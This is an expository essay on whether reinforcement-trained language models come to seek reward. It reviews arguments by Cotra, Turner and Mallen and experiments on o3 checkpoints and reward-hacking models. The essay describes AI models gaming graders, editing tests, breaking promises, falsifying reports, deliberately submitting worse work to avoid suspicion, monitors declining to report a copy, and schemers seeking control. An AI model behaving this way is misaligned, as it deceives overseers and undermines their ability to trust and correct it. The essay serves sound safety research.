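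Cotra argues that her training setup would push Alex to act against its designers' intentions whenever doing so scores better. She starts with the systematic mistakes made by the people who judge Alex's work. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for example, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. In a modern company, Alex might make a supply chain more efficient from day to day but more likely to fail in a rare crisis, because evaluators notice the efficiency more easily than the added risk.

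Alex has to know about such mistakes to exploit them. Cotra expects it to have high "situational awareness", meaning knowledge of what it is, how it is trained and what its evaluators believe, because much of its reward depends on people's reactions and its research requires it to understand machine learning. She compares Alex to a junior lawyer who knows that how much they drink with colleagues after work will affect whether they make partner.

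Training then favours using this knowledge. Suppose the evaluators hold a false belief that matters in 2% of tasks. In those tasks an honest answer earns 0 and the answer they expect earns 1, while in all the others an honest answer earns 1. An agent that is always honest averages 0.98, and one that recognises the 2% and gives the expected answer there averages 1. But the second agent does worse than the first if it also misreads the evaluators in more than about 2% of the other tasks and loses the reward there.

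Cotra calls the second strategy "playing the training game". Better evaluators, or tests that tempt Alex to misbehave, would change which actions score well, and she expects such measures to remove most everyday misbehaviour. But Alex would then score best by estimating how likely it was that it was being tested. In her view, honesty can at best score as well as playing the training game, and only if training contains no situation where Alex could tell that deception would earn more reward.

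Cotra allows that Alex might want something other than reward. Suppose it had developed the aim of helping people. Acting on that aim openly would sometimes reduce its reward, so training would keep pushing it to change the aim or stop acting on it. If the aim survived, Alex would probably be playing the training game just as well as an agent with any other aim. Its behaviour in the lab would not show whether it wanted to help people, get reward or achieve something no one had thought of. Cotra expects most of these agents to try to seize control after deployment, because control would let them set their own reward or protect whatever else they cared about.

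This is a good reason not to infer Alex's motives from its scores, but a weaker reason to think Alex would have lost an honest disposition, because a real network might keep a habit that slightly lowers its reward. Some researchers told Cotra that honest strategies may be simpler or easier for training to find. She replies that it would be risky to rely on training being able to produce a scientist but unable to remove a habit that consistently lowers its score.

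### The argument that reward is not the agent's goal

Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that even if training selects for reward, the trained agent need not want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He doubts that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce such an agent.

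Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update mostly strengthens those computations. It strengthens computations about the button only if they were already helping to choose the action. Turner points out that if the robot always worked in a blue room, nobody would assume it had learned to put rubbish away for the sake of blue walls.

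The robot may later discover what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, the update would make it more likely to press the button again, and it would spend less time putting rubbish away. A robot that cares about clean rooms therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

One objection is that training selects agents that get high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training can't favour wanting reward over wanting to reach the goal or red objects.

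Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs require the agent to explore far more than a real one could. An agent that tried every available action in the real world would soon destroy itself. A real agent therefore leaves some actions untried, and if it never tries tampering with its reward, the updates can't strengthen tampering.

### Replies to Turner

Turner shows that an agent's aim doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. This weakens Cotra's argument less, because that argument is mainly about behaviour. An agent that studies its evaluators to be useful, or to avoid changes to its aims, may get the same reward as one that values reward for its own sake.

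He also limits his argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly, and accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans for reward, is an exception. A question on the forum LessWrong, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection is strongest for agents that predict the reward of possible actions and choose the action with the highest prediction, since these use reward as a criterion by design.

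The rubbish robot starts without any concept of reward, but a language model has already read about graders, tests and reinforcement learning. It may therefore think about the grader in some of its first attempts, and if those attempts succeed, the updates can strengthen those thoughts. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how pre-training would affect his argument.

He also conceded that training on a broad set of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because thinking about what the grader rewards could help with every task. A skill for solving mazes, by comparison, improves only when the agent works on mazes.

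### A small model of learning to think about the grader

Suppose an agent thinks explicitly about the grader in a fraction $p$ of its attempts at a task. These attempts succeed with probability $a$ and the others with probability $b$, so its average success rate is

$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

Let $z$ be the log-odds of thinking about the grader and $y$ the log-odds of success without doing so. If training can adjust both, the average REINFORCE update is proportional to

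$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(a-b), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y} = (1-p)\,b(1-b).$$

With $p$ = 1%, $a$ = 50% and $b$ = 20%, these are about 0.003 and 0.158, so training improves the ordinary skill about 53 times as fast as it raises $p$. By the time the ordinary skill also succeeds half the time, thinking about the grader no longer gives an advantage, and $p$ is still about 1%.

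Now suppose the agent trains on many tasks, each needing a different ordinary skill. If thinking about the grader is a single habit that helps equally with all of them, its updates add up across tasks, while each ordinary skill gets updates only from its own task. The table shows the results of running the model until the ordinary skills reach a success rate of 50%, with $a$ held fixed.

| Number of tasks | Attempts that involve thinking about the grader |
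|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2.2% |
| 90 | 36% |
| 100 | Over 99% |

The share passes 50% at about 91 tasks. If the agent had initially thought about the grader in 10% of attempts instead of 1%, about 9 tasks would have been enough. A model that has read a lot about graders might therefore need far fewer different tasks in training before the share passes 50%.

These results depend on the assumption that ordinary skills don't transfer between tasks. If reading error messages carefully also helped with every task, the updates reinforcing it would add up in the same way. If thinking about the grader gave no advantage to begin with, the updates wouldn't favour it, however many tasks there were. The model shows how varied training could unintentionally produce a reward-seeker, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

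### Several motives with the same score

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops Redwood researcher Alex Mallen's account of selection. Training and testing act on an agent's behaviour, so they favour any motive that leads to behaviour developers keep. In this account, a motive's "fitness" is the influence it will have on the deployed model's behaviour, and reward is only one step towards that influence.

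A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the return that training credits to its present action. A deployment-influence seeker wants to be the model used after training, and would give up reward for that. Mallen calls all three "fitness-seekers". A schemer has some further aim, usually a long-term one, and scores well so that it can pursue that aim later. An agent might also have no single motive, only a collection of drives that together lead it to score well.

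Mallen considers fitness-seekers plausible because a single aim applies to every task. The same is true of schemers, but a schemer must also reason that it should score well only as long as this serves its real aim. That extra reasoning may fade if it never changes what the agent does in training. Mallen stresses that none of these outcomes is certain and that real agents would probably have mixed motives.

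Reward-on-the-episode and return-on-the-action seekers behave alike when γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, because every action's return then equals the reward for the episode. They behave differently if training credits each turn only with its own reward, as in MONA. Suppose the coupon agent, trained this way, can write a note that lowers this turn's reward by 0.1 and raises the next turn's by 0.5. A reward-on-the-episode seeker writes the note, gaining 0.4 overall, while a return-on-the-action seeker doesn't, because the note lowers this turn's reward.

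On an ordinary coupon repair, agents with any of these motives would edit the faulty line, run the test and submit. The table shows how idealised versions of these agents might differ in two other situations. In the first, the developers credibly offer the agent the maximum reward for abandoning the repair, but say they won't deploy a model that accepts. In the second, the agent can leave hidden instructions that would influence a later model, with no risk of discovery and no effect on its own reward or deployment.

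| What the agent wants | Ordinary repair | Offer of maximum reward | Chance to influence a later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working shop | Repairs the code | Declines | No reason to take it |
| Reward on the episode | Repairs the code | Accepts | No reason to take it |
| Return on the action | Repairs the code | Accepts | No reason to take it |
| To be deployed | Repairs the code | Declines | No reason to take it |
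| A long-term aim | Repairs the code | Declines | Takes it if this serves the aim |

The offer separates agents that want reward now from the rest, but it doesn't separate the intended agent from one that wants to be deployed or has a hidden long-term aim. A small long-term aim could also change the last column for any of the agents, since they lose nothing by taking the chance.

The two motivations can also lead to different behaviour when a model monitors a copy of itself. If the copy alters the coupon test, a monitor that wants reward for its own episode should report the change, because it gets no reward when the copy succeeds. A monitor that wants to be deployed might not report it, since developers could respond by withdrawing both models. The reward-seeking monitor may also stop reporting once attacks become too subtle for developers to recognise, because it would no longer expect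 reward for a correct report.

The effect of these motives also depends on what the agent counts as an episode. An agent that expects reward after one short task has little opportunity to seize control of the reward process. An agent that treats months of deployment as a single episode has more time to do so and more to gain. Mallen notes that an episode in this sense need not match one transcript. For example, if developers separately reward a later confession of cheating, the confession is a separate episode.

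### Changing what a model believes about reward

When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves like one that tries to satisfy its developers. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research distinguished the two by changing what the models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

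Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to test a capable model, because the model may recognise the test. In one example where the grader and the user preferred different coding styles, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and used the user's style. The team therefore gave the models new beliefs by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. These described what the grader rewarded but not how AI models responded, so that a model could not simply copy the behaviour.

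Giving the model a single new belief produced misleading results. An early experiment used a version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading documents saying that EU law required a certain coding style, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aims to help users might follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

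The team solved this by giving two copies of a model opposite pairs of beliefs. One copy learned that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python language, and that users preferred ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the rates at which the two copies use comprehensions:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers them, users don't}) - R(\text{users prefer them, grader doesn't}).$$

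The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with users and zero if it ignores both. For most comparisons, the team used the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit.

The team first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. The version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the result leaves some doubt about the method's reliability.

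### Results from training o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The team compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law in pairs. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of the six pairs, three features of coding style and two directions of belief, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

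On average, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly over each of the other three. In pairs without the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints had simply learned more from the documents, which should have widened those gaps too. The growing preference for the grader was clear on short Python tasks and a test of promise-keeping, but results were mixed on two other sets of tasks.

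The team also tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. The model then had to break the promise or fail the coding task. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

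| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the beliefs multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and 68 in the late one. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the checkpoints. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

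These results are strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, but they don't show why the model cared what the grader rewarded. An agent that wants reward on the episode, wants to be deployed or has a long-term aim could break the promise for the same reason. The test also doesn't show that the model is a reward optimiser by Turner's definition, because the action that pleased the grader also completed the task. A stricter test would make the model choose between finishing the task for no reward and leaving it undone for a reward.

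As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew its attention to honesty. This affects the individual rates more than the gap between them. The results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so their rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. If a model showed no gap, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might not have recalled the new beliefs while working.

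### Reward hackers and the grader

Training that rewards cheating might teach a model only a particular trick, such as deleting a difficult test, or a more general habit of doing whatever the grader rewards. To tell these apart, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a reward for passing the tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. The team measured how far each model and its original version followed the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops, which had nothing to do with editing tests.

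| Model | Average gap before training to cheat | Average gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that both models had learned something more general about satisfying graders. Kimi K2.5's weaker result matches Redwood's impression that it had learned less from training. The test may also have suited Kimi K2.5 less well, because all the documents were about OpenAI's grader and Kimi K2.5 is not an OpenAI model.

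### Signs in frontier models

The evidence from newer models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues report that early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work to suit it. Monitoring the model's internal activity also revealed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Checking only the written reasoning would therefore miss some cases.

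A model can be aware of a grader without wanting its approval, just as a student can know that an essay will be marked without writing it for the mark. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 came closer to showing that this awareness affects behaviour. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. Anthropic describes the changes as mostly in style and presentation, and found no large increase in harmful behaviour. The result shows that the representation influenced what the model did, but not that the model's main aim was the grader's approval.

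Another case from Anthropic is harder to explain as a simple desire for a high score. A model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that wanted to be deployed might do this, and so might one with a long-term aim, or a reward-seeker that expected someone to check its work and lower the reward. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to vary whether a check could affect the reward, the model's deployment or both.

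### The same reward with a different prompt

What an agent learns from cheating can also depend on its instructions. Suppose the coupon agent alters the test and gets a reward of 1. The update strengthens a rule-breaking action if the agent's instructions were to repair the code and leave the tests alone, but a permitted action if they allowed any way of passing the test. The action and the reward are the same in both cases, but the instructions are part of the history the agent acts on, so the two updates change the network differently and may generalise differently.

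Developers call the second approach "inoculation prompting". In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses for its own models. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that rewarding unintended behaviour can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, and that inoculation prompting can partly prevent this by bringing the instructions closer to what training rewards.

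This supports Turner's view that the reward alone doesn't determine what an agent learns. It also gives developers a way to influence generalisation when they can't remove every loophole from a test. But the agent still learns how to cheat. Højmark and colleagues report that later work by Dubiński and colleagues found inoculation prompting can lead to undesirable generalisation. Developers can check for this by removing the permission from the prompt and measuring how often the model still cheats. If it stops, its cheating depends on the permission, at least in situations like the test. This doesn't show whether it stopped out of respect for the user's wishes or because it expected the grader to penalise cheating.

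### Honest tests

The offer of maximum reward in the coupon example is a simple form of what Mallen calls an "honest test". In the full version, developers give a model real control over its own weights and training in an isolated system and tell it the truth about its situation. A model that seeks only reward on the episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it.

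The test works only if the model believes the offer. A reward-seeker might decline because it expects the developers to interrupt it and penalise it for accepting. Developers could build a reputation for keeping such promises. Even then, a model that declined might be a reward-seeker that didn't trust them, an agent that wanted to be deployed, a schemer or the helpful agent they intended. Accepting the offer is therefore much more informative than declining it.

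If developers train a model that fails to decline such offers, it may simply learn to distrust the offers. Developers may also favour agents that want to be deployed, since these agents have a reason to pass any test that could lead to their removal. Højmark and colleagues' method has the same problem, because training against the measured gap could teach a model to recognise invented documents instead of changing what it pursues.

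Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training and using them only to compare training methods. Mallen warns that this is not enough, because repeatedly changing the training until a model passes also selects for models that pass. When a change improves the results, developers therefore need to find out why before treating the higher score as evidence of better motives.
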